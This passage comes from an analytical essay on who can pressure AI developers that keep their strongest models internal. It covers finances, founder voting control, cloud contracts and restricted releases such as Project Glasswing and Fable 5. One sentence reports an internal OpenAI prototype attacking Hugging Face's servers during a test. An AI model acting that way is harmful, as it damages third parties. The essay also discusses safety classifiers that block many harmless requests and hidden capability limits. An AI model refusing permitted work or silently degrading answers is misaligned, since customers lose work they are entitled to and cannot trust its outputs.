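This is too generous, because Anthropic has other expenses and its costs are rising quickly. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion in the second quarter. They included $5.0 billion for computing rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than computing ordered years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

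Anthropic also raised $117.6 billion before fees by selling shares in November. The table shows how long its June cash would last without any sales to customers, both alone and with the November money added. The combined figure ignores whatever Anthropic earned or spent in between.

| What Anthropic keeps paying for | Cost per year | $131.7 billion lasts | $249.3 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
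| Research at the first-half rate | $19.4 billion | 6.8 years | 12.9 years |
| Everything except serving customers, at the first-half rate | $29.2 billion | 4.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Everything at the third-quarter rate, without the donation charge | $62.1 billion | 2.1 years | 4.0 years |
| Promised purchases and leases | $70.7 billion, then about $117 billion | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

The last row assumes that Anthropic pays the same amount each year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The payments will probably start lower and rise, so the money would last somewhat longer, but the row also leaves out salaries and all other expenses. On these assumptions, Anthropic would run out in the spring of 2029 even with the November money.

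A developer that withholds only its best model loses much less than one that sells nothing. Suppose customers would spend 30 per cent less if they could buy only older models. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $20 billion a year, and the November money would cover that for almost six years. If this is about right, customers can't force the release of a model by threatening to buy less for a few months.

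But Anthropic is counting on growth as well as its present sales. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." At the third-quarter rate, its revenue is about $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes suppliers over the next 12 months. In the following years, it would need about 70 per cent more revenue just to cover its payments to suppliers.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a sales forecast it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That should leave some room for sales to fall short of expectations, but how much is less certain now that the promised payments are so large.

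Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 47 per cent after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled because people disliked several of its models, Fable's data retention rule caused problems, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that the third quarter is seasonally weak. If the quality of rival models contributed to the slowdown, a developer selling only older models could stop growing within a few months, long before it ran out of cash.

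### Older models and the developer's own products

Older models are the easiest substitute, because the developer already has them and customers have built products on them. When the developer sells them instead, customers who find an older model good enough keep their leverage, but those who need the newest one lose it.

A small group of large customers may matter most. Rijo reports that by the end of September about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic over the previous 12 months, out of more than 11,900 that had spent at least $100,000. Emerson thought the weaker side's best move was to act together, which is more practical for 250 firms than for thousands. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. A firm that has increased its spending that fast might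 also cut it quickly if its contract allows. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists the volatility of large customers among the risks to the company.

The developer could instead use its best model to make its own products, as Kantrowitz recommends. Anthropic would still need people to buy them, but it would depend less on deployers such as Cursor and more on users of its own tools. Individual users are harder to organise than companies. They can still put pressure on a developer, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, but they complain about the product they have and may not know which model it uses.

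A developer could sell only the results of its model's work, such as a new drug. The buyer would need to know whether the drug was safe and effective, but would have little reason to ask how the developer used the model for its own research.

### Investors who can't outvote the founders

Investors put more than three times as much money into Anthropic in November as customers had paid it in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public offering (Anthropic, 2026). Another $26.0 billion came from seven suppliers and partners: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

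These investors got very little control in return. The seven partners bought Class N shares, which normally have no votes, while an ordinary Class A share has one. Anthropic's seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. It gives them no claim on profits, but if they vote together they can't lose such a vote, however many shares other people buy.

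The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the directors, so the founders' votes don't decide who holds most of the board's seats. Anthropic kept this arrangement in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed two days before trading began. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

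If the founders wanted to keep a model internal, ordinary shareholders couldn't vote to release it or restrict its use. They could sell their shares, but this would put less pressure on the developer than customers leaving. The developer loses income when a customer leaves, but if a shareholder sells to another investor, it keeps the money it originally got for the share. A falling share price hurts the company mainly if it wants to raise more money or use shares to pay staff or buy another company.

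Customers can have some influence through the share price. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors kept to that ratio, losing customers who spend $1 billion a year would reduce the company's value by about $22 billion. Investors don't value companies so mechanically, but when a developer is about to sell shares, customers can clearly matter more to it than the amount they spend would suggest. Anthropic has now completed a very large sale of shares, so this influence is probably weaker than it was in September.

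Shareholders probably wouldn't want to limit internal use either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop". He notes Anthropic's warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. LeMagIT reports that Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code. Investors who bought shares after reading this may regard an internal model that speeds up research as a good use of their money.

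The public did learn something new from Anthropic's warnings to investors. In June, the company had judged that Mythos 5 met neither of its conditions for automated research. In its amended prospectus of November 2, it said that it "may imminently meet" the second condition, a dramatic acceleration of progress attributable to AI. Companies selling shares must publicly disclose serious risks. Shareholders may therefore help the public more by giving the company a reason to disclose risks than by using the information to restrain it.

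OpenAI also raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the website anintent, which credits TechCrunch. By December it was seeking private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was lower than it had first hoped for. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot calculate how long its cash would last.

### Lenders who want to see sales

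Borrowing gives power to a different group, the lenders, who can set conditions before they hand over the money and demand more if the borrower has trouble paying. Amazon has both invested in Anthropic and offered it credit. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the credit becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the arrangement expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing.

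Other lenders depend on Anthropic indirectly, because they lend to the owners of data centres it has agreed to rent. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the owners can finance the data centres because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

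A developer that built up large debts and then stopped selling its best model might come under pressure from lenders instead of customers. Lenders usually get no share of the extra profit if a secret research project succeeds, but they can lose their money if it fails. They are therefore likely to prefer steady sales to a long period of internal research, and could push the developer to release the model when shareholders would be happy to wait. They would have no particular reason to ask for safer internal use, or for safeguards that reduce sales.

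Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This would make it less dependent on cloud partners, but it would have to spend a great deal on buildings and chips before it could use them, so it would probably have to borrow more or sell more shares.

### A parent company or a government

Google DeepMind doesn't have to fund its research by selling models, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. When an API customer leaves, Google loses a much smaller share of its income than Anthropic would. DeepMind depends instead on Alphabet's management, which wants better models for its search engine and other products. That gives Alphabet a reason to release a model to the public, but it needn't be the best one, and people inside the company make that decision.

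Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for DeepMind, so the calculation for Anthropic can't be repeated for DeepMind. But Anthropic's customers help pay for Google's business. Rijo reports that Anthropic has promised about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. If those customers moved to another developer that rented its computers from Google, Anthropic would lose the sales, but Google might lose very little.

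A government could pay for a developer's research by buying its services, lending it money or buying a stake in it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may use its position to ask for fewer limits on how models are used, rather than more. A government would also have less reason than other customers to want a public release, because a model may be worth more to it if foreign armies and hackers can't buy it.

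Ownership would not automatically give the public control either. If a state-owned investment fund held half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, the present rules would entitle it to a large part of any profits the company paid out, but the founders could still outvote it. To give the public control, the law creating the fund would also have to change the voting rules. Officials would then have a say over internal models that no customer or shareholder has now, and the public would have to rely on courts, legislators and elections to stop officials from misusing that power.

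## What cloud partners keep when they have less to resell

Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI models meant only for internal use. The companies changed their agreement in April 2026 without mentioning these rights, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has them. No other cloud company has announced a similar claim on a developer's internal models. Anthropic has very large contracts with its cloud partners, but the publicly known terms concern computing capacity, money and shares.

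A cloud partner may resell a developer's models, supply the developer with computing capacity and own shares in it. Internal-only use affects each role differently, so the partner can lose money in one while making it in another.

### Less to resell, more to rent out

When a developer withholds its newest model, a cloud company that resells its models loses its share of the sales that model would have brought. Patience (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic counts the full price of a Claude sale through a cloud as its own revenue and records the cloud's share as a sales and marketing cost. Suppose the cloud keeps 20 cents of each dollar, and its customers would spend 30 per cent less if they could get only older models. The cloud would then lose $60 million for every $1 billion of Claude it had been selling.

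Cloud partners can earn far more from renting out computers than from reselling models. Sean reports that Anthropic has promised at least $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, on top of its $121.3 billion commitment to Google. Spread evenly over ten years, the Amazon minimum would be $11 billion a year, which Amazon would earn even if Anthropic used every chip for research.

Cloud companies also have other models to sell. The journalist 陆 (2026) reports in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* that Microsoft released seven of its own models in June and that Amazon is developing some too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, so none of them would lose customers to the others if Anthropic withheld a model from all three. If one stopped selling Claude in protest, its customers could buy it from another cloud or directly from Anthropic. A reseller therefore has little leverage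 over a developer and little reason to pressure it.

A supplier of computing capacity could do more damage by withdrawing it. In 2025, payments to Microsoft made up about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue (broadly, the cost of serving customers) and close to half of its total spending, according to capefearadvisors. But OpenAI was already finding alternatives. It arranged to use Google's cloud that summer, and in February 2026 it announced plans to buy two gigawatts of capacity, measured by the electricity the computers can draw, on Amazon's own chips, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

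Microsoft had come to depend on OpenAI. In the quarter ending September 30, 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 per cent of its revenue and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). For the year to June, the total was $24.1 billion, which 陆 estimates may have been 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose most of its AI business and might have trouble collecting the debt.

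Part of the $24.1 billion was a share of OpenAI's revenue, which depends on sales. The rest paid for services such as cloud computing, which OpenAI also needs for research. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, told investors he would think better of Microsoft's AI business if services made up more of the total. The split would also show how much Microsoft could lose if OpenAI sells less and does more research.

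Minimum payments also weaken a supplier's threats. Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft only as they deliver capacity, so a supplier that withheld capacity would lose income. The supplier also couldn't choose which work stopped. If it took away a tenth of Anthropic's chips, Anthropic could reduce the public's access to Claude and keep running the internal model for its researchers as before.

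### Shares that gain a vote when the partner sells them

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its strategic partners are the main holders of its non-voting Class N shares. If a partner sells these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Even if the partners could vote their shares, they couldn't outvote the founders on most matters.

The largest partners also face caps on their stakes. Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in June 2026 and had agreed not to go above 15 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). The contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

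Partners' shares in a developer may still make them more willing to accept internal-only use. Amazon reported $53.4 billion in pre-tax non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its investment in Anthropic. If investors believe that an internal model will put Anthropic ahead of its rivals, Amazon's stake could gain far more value than Amazon loses in sales by offering an older model on Bedrock. If they think Anthropic is losing customers by withholding the model, Amazon loses as a reseller and as a shareholder. Amazon's incentives therefore depend on what investors believe, and investors could misjudge how useful or dangerous the model is.

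### What Microsoft could claim from OpenAI

Contracts can give cloud companies more influence over AI developers than their shares do. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a US Federal Trade Commission staff report from January 2025, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies obtained equity and some rights to share in revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to be a developer's exclusive partner. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud.

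The FTC staff worried that cloud companies could get sensitive technical and business information that their competitors couldn't. This is a reasonable worry about competition, but cloud partners would need some of that information to act as a check on internal models.

The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October show what such rights can cover. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) would end at different times. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would last through 2030, or until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), if that happened earlier. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

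OpenAI gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, but otherwise excluded model weights and architecture from that category. Microsoft's rights to a model's weights therefore probably lasted longer if the model was meant for sale than if it was meant only for internal use.

Suppose OpenAI finished two equally capable models in 2027, intending to sell one and keep the other for its researchers. Under the October terms, Microsoft would at first have rights to both. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would lose its rights to the internal model but keep its rights to the commercial one through 2032. It would therefore lose its claim on internal models at about the time they became most powerful. The panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI declared it, and an internal model might well prompt that declaration.

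The arrangement depends heavily on OpenAI's intentions. A developer can finish a model before deciding whether to sell it, or change its mind later. The announcement included no way to settle disagreements over which group a model belonged to.

OpenAI later announced new funding and new partners. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft said that this did not change the terms they had published in October. OpenAI (2026) announced the next amendment on April 27, and 陆 mentions no further revision in an account of the partnership published in August. The main terms changed as follows:

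| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has rights through 2032 | Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Models meant only for internal use | Microsoft has rights until verified AGI or through 2030 | No announced change |
| Sales through clouds | API sales only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Products come to Azure first, but OpenAI can sell them on any cloud |
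| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | A share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | No announced change | Microsoft stops paying a share of revenue |

Microsoft's October rights to internal-only models most likely survive in some form, because an amendment usually leaves in force the terms it does not change, but only the full text of the contract could confirm this. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technological progress, so the companies may have dropped the AGI test for research as well, in which case Microsoft's rights would run through 2030. Microsoft would have even broader rights if "models" in the April licence meant every model, sold or not, but that seems less likely because the October terms treated internal-only models separately. Microsoft may also have given up its research rights in return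 for something else.

The amendment reduced Microsoft's advantages over other companies. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it was the second time OpenAI's IP became less available to Microsoft, after the October changes. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company still had access to OpenAI's frontier models and agent products through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026).

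The April terms also gave OpenAI a new reason to keep its best model internal. Patience put OpenAI's share of sales through Microsoft's cloud at about 20 cents per dollar. If Microsoft now pays nothing on these sales, OpenAI earns no direct income when Microsoft resells its newest model, and it loses customers who might otherwise have bought from OpenAI directly. Microsoft's right to receive products first doesn't help it if OpenAI decides not to make a product.

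Microsoft has mostly used its access to improve its own business. On a 2026 earnings call, it told investors that it was building on OpenAI's IP to evaluate its products and cut costs. Its examples included making a research feature of its Copilot assistant faster and more accurate. The October terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP for this before AGI was declared, it had to keep its models within computing limits far above what developers used to train the leading models of the time. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft as now free to compete directly with OpenAI.

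If Microsoft obtained an internal-only model on such terms, one more company could use it, which would partly address the worry about a small group having AI that nobody else can match. But Microsoft's access would do little to restrain OpenAI's use of the model, because Microsoft would have its own reasons to use it for the same kind of research.

### What Anthropic's partners can withhold

Each of Anthropic's suppliers has less influence than the size of its contract suggests. In September 2026, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, mostly under non-cancellable deals, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Beyond those six partners, capefearadvisors lists a 20-year lease on a data centre in Kentucky and a contract with the cloud company CoreWeave reportedly worth $6.8 billion. Anthropic couldn't quickly replace a large supplier,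 but it could move its most important work to the others.

Google has also promised money that it could withhold. In April it committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, giving it $10 billion at once and making the other $30 billion conditional on milestones, according to Nolan. The contracts that Rijo examined let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. If Anthropic kept its best model internal and missed a target as a result, Google could use this condition to press Anthropic to release the model.

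The condition would have worried Anthropic more before November, when it raised almost four times the conditional amount by selling shares. Revenue of any kind also counts toward the condition, so Anthropic might meet a target without making internal use safer, for example by selling older models or weakening a safeguard that customers disliked.

Other suppliers give Anthropic more time to operate without revenue. Broadcom is helping to finance its chip rent with $42 billion of notes at 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. This delays the point at which Anthropic needs customers' money to pay for the chips, but it is expensive. If Anthropic owed the full $42 billion for five years and paid nothing, the debt would grow to about $65 billion.

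SpaceX is in a better position to withdraw. It rents capacity in two data centre clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. The full rate is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to more than a fifth of Anthropic's total costs in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, also has a rival model, Grok, so he could have a competitive reason to give notice even though SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year.

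Three months' notice would give Anthropic time to rent other computers, though probably at a high price, and to decide which work to cut. Anthropic's internal models had led its public ones by an average of two months, which is shorter than the notice period, so if SpaceX objected to a particular internal model, Anthropic's researchers might have moved on to a better one before the computers were switched off. The threat to switch them off would work better against a research programme that needed this capacity for years, though Anthropic could weaken that threat by giving notice itself once it had found a replacement.

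Outsiders know the price and notice period because SpaceX disclosed them when it sold shares to the public. Supplier filings aren't always as informative. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about a guarantee for its chip financing, but its filing referred only to "a customer". These documents can show how much computing capacity a developer has rented and sometimes how soon it could lose that capacity, but a rental contract doesn't show which models will run on the computers.

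### When the cloud company is also the developer

Google doesn't need such a contract with an outside cloud company to develop its Gemini models. Google DeepMind can train and run them on Google-designed chips in Google's own data centres. If Google keeps a model internal, its cloud business has less to sell, while its researchers may want more of Google's computers. Managers of the cloud business can object, but Alphabet's top management decides between the cloud business and the researchers. No outside company has a position at Google comparable to Microsoft's at OpenAI.

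Google's relationship with Anthropic shows why giving a cloud partner more power over internal models could be a bad idea. Google supplies Anthropic with computing power, resells Claude, owns a large stake in Anthropic and competes with it. If Google had the right to inspect Anthropic's internal models, it might spot a danger that Anthropic had missed. It would also learn how Anthropic's research was going, and could use what it learned to improve Gemini. Anthropic could reasonably prefer an independent evaluator with no competing product.

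Amazon's position is similar because it develops its own models and has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A partner with a large stake in two developers may not want either to gain an overwhelming lead. But it could also keep quiet about a problem at either company to protect both investments.

### Obtaining, inspecting or stopping an internal model

OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so the prototype is a good test case for Microsoft's rights to internal models. If the October terms on those models were still in force, Microsoft had a legal claim to the prototype as research IP. Microsoft could use that claim only if it knew the prototype existed, and OpenAI had not announced any duty to tell Microsoft about each new internal model. Microsoft's rights might have let it use the model in its own work, but OpenAI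 had announced nothing that would let Microsoft forbid the test in which the model attacked Hugging Face.

The reported terms of Anthropic's contracts give Amazon, Google and SpaceX no comparable claim. A cloud company can find out how much capacity a customer is using, and because it controls the computers, it might be technically able to find out more. But searching through a customer's confidential work without permission would give every other customer a reason to leave. METR's staff, who worked inside Anthropic by invitation, had restricted access to its unreleased models, and none of the reported contract terms gives a cloud partner that much.

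These terms also don't give any partner a veto over internal deployment. SpaceX could take away its computers after 90 days. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all stopped supplying Anthropic at once, they could probably halt most of its research and most of its service to customers. But they would together lose at least $276.2 billion in promised payments, and an agreement among competitors to cut off another competitor could break competition law.

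Partners have a better chance to demand access before they sign. In October 2025, Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. In the negotiations, it secured a stake of roughly 27 per cent, longer rights to OpenAI's models and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could also have asked for independent tests of OpenAI's internal models. The only safety condition the companies announced was that Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails".

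## Limited releases and the customers they favour

Instead of selling a model to everyone or keeping it internal, a developer can sell it to a few organisations, restrict what the model does for everyone else, or sell only the results of the model's work. Anthropic did all three in 2026, and for 19 days in June a US government order also affected who could use its newest models. Customers got different things, so they had different reasons to pressure the developer or to avoid doing so.

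### The first fifty organisations

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

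The security case for limiting Mythos Preview's release was strong. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into attacks. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Opus 4.6 had written working exploits for Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. OpenAI had no comparable evidence when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, a decision Gary Marcus likened to this one.

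Defenders need time to write a fix, test it and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

Besides safer software, the partners gained an early view of what AI could now do, because many had used the model for several weeks before their competitors heard about it in the announcement. JPMorgan was the only bank among the first invitees, and within days the board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too. Alarm about the model led the US treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve to summon America's biggest banks to discuss the risks that AI posed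 to their security. Most of those banks had to prepare for AI-assisted attacks without access to the model.

Organisations that Anthropic had left out spent the next two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. They had to meet its security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Without a full list, outsiders can't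 check how Anthropic applied its criteria, and a firm still waiting may not know whether its competitor has access.

An invented example shows why these firms lobbied instead of threatening to leave. Suppose access to the model improves a security company's product enough to earn it $5 million a year. If its only competitor has no access, the company also takes $3 million of business from that competitor. Letting the competitor in would cost the company that $3 million, so it has little reason to campaign for wider access. The competitor would gain $8 million from access, $5 million from a better product and $3 million from recovering its lost business, so its best move is to stay on good terms with the developer. Once it has access, it also has a reason to want other companies kept out.

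Selective access makes the kind of coalition Emerson described harder to form, because each firm can hope for a private deal worth more to it than a better deal for everyone.

### What the developer gains from exclusivity

The Economist published *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* nine days after the Glasswing announcement. The article argued that a restricted release helps a developer commercially by preventing distillation, letting a developer short of computing capacity add customers only when it has room, and drawing users from products such as Cursor to the developer's own tools. It added that exclusivity is good marketing, as the Asian lender's board had shown.

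Events since then best support the point about computing capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public in June, it included the model in most subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had enough capacity. Distillation seems to have mattered less, since Anthropic was willing to sell Fable 5 widely once it had classifiers to detect distillation attempts. The advantage over companies like Cursor was short-lived in coding, because they could offer Fable 5 from its public launch, but it lasted longer in cybersecurity, where the public version is deliberately weak.

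The security and commercial explanations are hard to separate because the same customers often fit both. Most of the eleven named partners are very large companies that any supplier would like to please, but they also maintain software that billions of people use. Anthropic's later actions are better evidence. Within about two months it had quadrupled the number of organisations in the programme, put a safeguarded model of the same class on general sale, and offered existing partners an upgrade at less than half the price. A company interested mainly in exclusivity would have had reason to move more slowly. But Anthropic had admitted only about 200 organisations, and it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

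OpenAI took a similar approach a week after Glasswing began, when it announced a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking abilities for vetted users. It later offered them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Firms that Anthropic turned down could therefore apply to OpenAI. This made them less dependent on either company, though they would still have to persuade one of the two that they deserved access.

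### One model at two strengths

Anthropic said that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 except in the few sessions where its classifiers passed requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. That is reassuring to a law firm but means little to a company that tests networks for security flaws, because most of that company's work may fall within the restricted subjects.

The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic designed them to let through only requests that look clearly safe, which makes it harder to disguise a dangerous one. How much this inconveniences a customer depends partly on how it uses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answers blocked requests and the user gets a notice. An API customer by default gets a refusal with a reason, but it can have Anthropic pass such requests to another model automatically or program its own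 software to do so. If a deployer has done neither, its product may fail in front of its users.

Safeguards on biology requests can also favour the developer. At launch, Fable 5 redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Meanwhile, Anthropic's protein designers were using Mythos 5, which the company said made parts of their drug design work about ten times faster. One study produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 protein targets, and the company was investigating those candidates. A drug company could therefore be paying for Fable 5 while Anthropic's scientists did similar work with a better tool.

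Anthropic restricted the biology model for a serious reason, because its skills could help someone design a dangerous virus. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The company planned to give a small number of outside biologists access, then expand it as its safeguards improved. Still, customers who wanted the model had to rely on a possible competitor to decide when they could safely have it.

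Ordinary customers later got Anthropic to relax some of these restrictions on Fable 5, but the safeguards had never limited Anthropic's own use of the model in the same way.

### Limits that customers couldn't see

At first, users couldn't see the limits on Fable 5's help with frontier AI development. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which said Anthropic could weaken that help by altering the customer's prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

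Customers can't complain about a restriction if they don't know when it affects them. If Fable 5 gave a bad answer about chip design, a customer couldn't tell whether the model was poor at the subject or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. A customer whose harmless work triggered the limits wouldn't know to ask for a correction. The policy affected very little traffic, but people doing AI research couldn't tell whether it affected theirs.

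Anthropic had kept the safeguard secret partly to save time. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one could also be narrower and interrupt fewer innocent users. After the protests, the company began openly handing these requests to Opus 4.8.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, objected both to the secrecy and to Anthropic using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, he proposed that a company worried about recursive self-improvement should forbid its own staff to use the best model for this research and let everyone else have it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition" and the leading company would not gain power over the others.

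Howard's proposal would not necessarily stop progress, because a company slightly behind could overtake the leader by using its model. The ban would then apply to the new leader, which another company could overtake in turn. Howard may not mind, since he personally opposes slowing AI down. The objection about power is stronger, because making the limits visible did not change who could use the model for frontier research.

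Other critics disagreed about whether the restriction was fair. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate competitive and safety reasons not to help others build frontier models, and calls only the secrecy a serious mistake. The Microsoft comparison is a good one for competition, but ordinary software tools don't carry the same risk of speeding up a dangerous technology.

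Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic had shown it was able and willing to alter a model silently to get the policy it wanted. This may be the most worrying point for deployers, and it is close to what the Pentagon had feared when it called the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic disclosed the original limits itself, in a 319-page document, but customers still have to trust the developer to disclose any other hidden limits.

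### Selling the results without the model

On August 21, 2026, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities. This lets customers benefit from the model without having access to it. They choose the code and get back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. They can't prompt Mythos 5 themselves, so they can't ask it to write an exploit. To apply a fix with AI, they have to use the models they already have in Claude Code.

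Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans for other security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. A hospital could then get a patch from its usual supplier without having to qualify for access to the model. This is probably the best way to help many defenders quickly while keeping the model away from attackers.

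Customers learn less about a model when they buy only its results. They can compare the flaws that two scanners find, but they can't try Mythos 5 on other work or discover a use that Anthropic didn't plan for. A security company that builds on Mythos 5 is in an even more awkward position, because Anthropic supplies its most important component, limits what that component may do, and sells Claude Security, which may compete with the finished product. If the company complains about the terms, Anthropic can reach the same customers through Claude Security.

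Thompson had predicted in June that Anthropic would offer more tools for particular kinds of work and restrict its API, and would justify both on safety grounds. Claude Security fits the prediction about tools. The prediction about the API has less support so far, because Anthropic still sells Fable models through its API and has made it easier for outsiders to apply for Mythos. Claude Security also differs from the strategy Kantrowitz described in Big Technology, in which a developer keeps its best model for its own products, because Anthropic is inviting other security companies to use the model.

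### Customers on different tiers

In October, Anthropic replaced much of the private selection with a larger application scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. It has three levels of access, and the Glasswing partners are moving to a level called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for life scientists. By November, customers could use the latest version of the model in several ways:

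| Customer | What it can use | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public and most businesses | Fable 5.2 with safeguards | A paid account |
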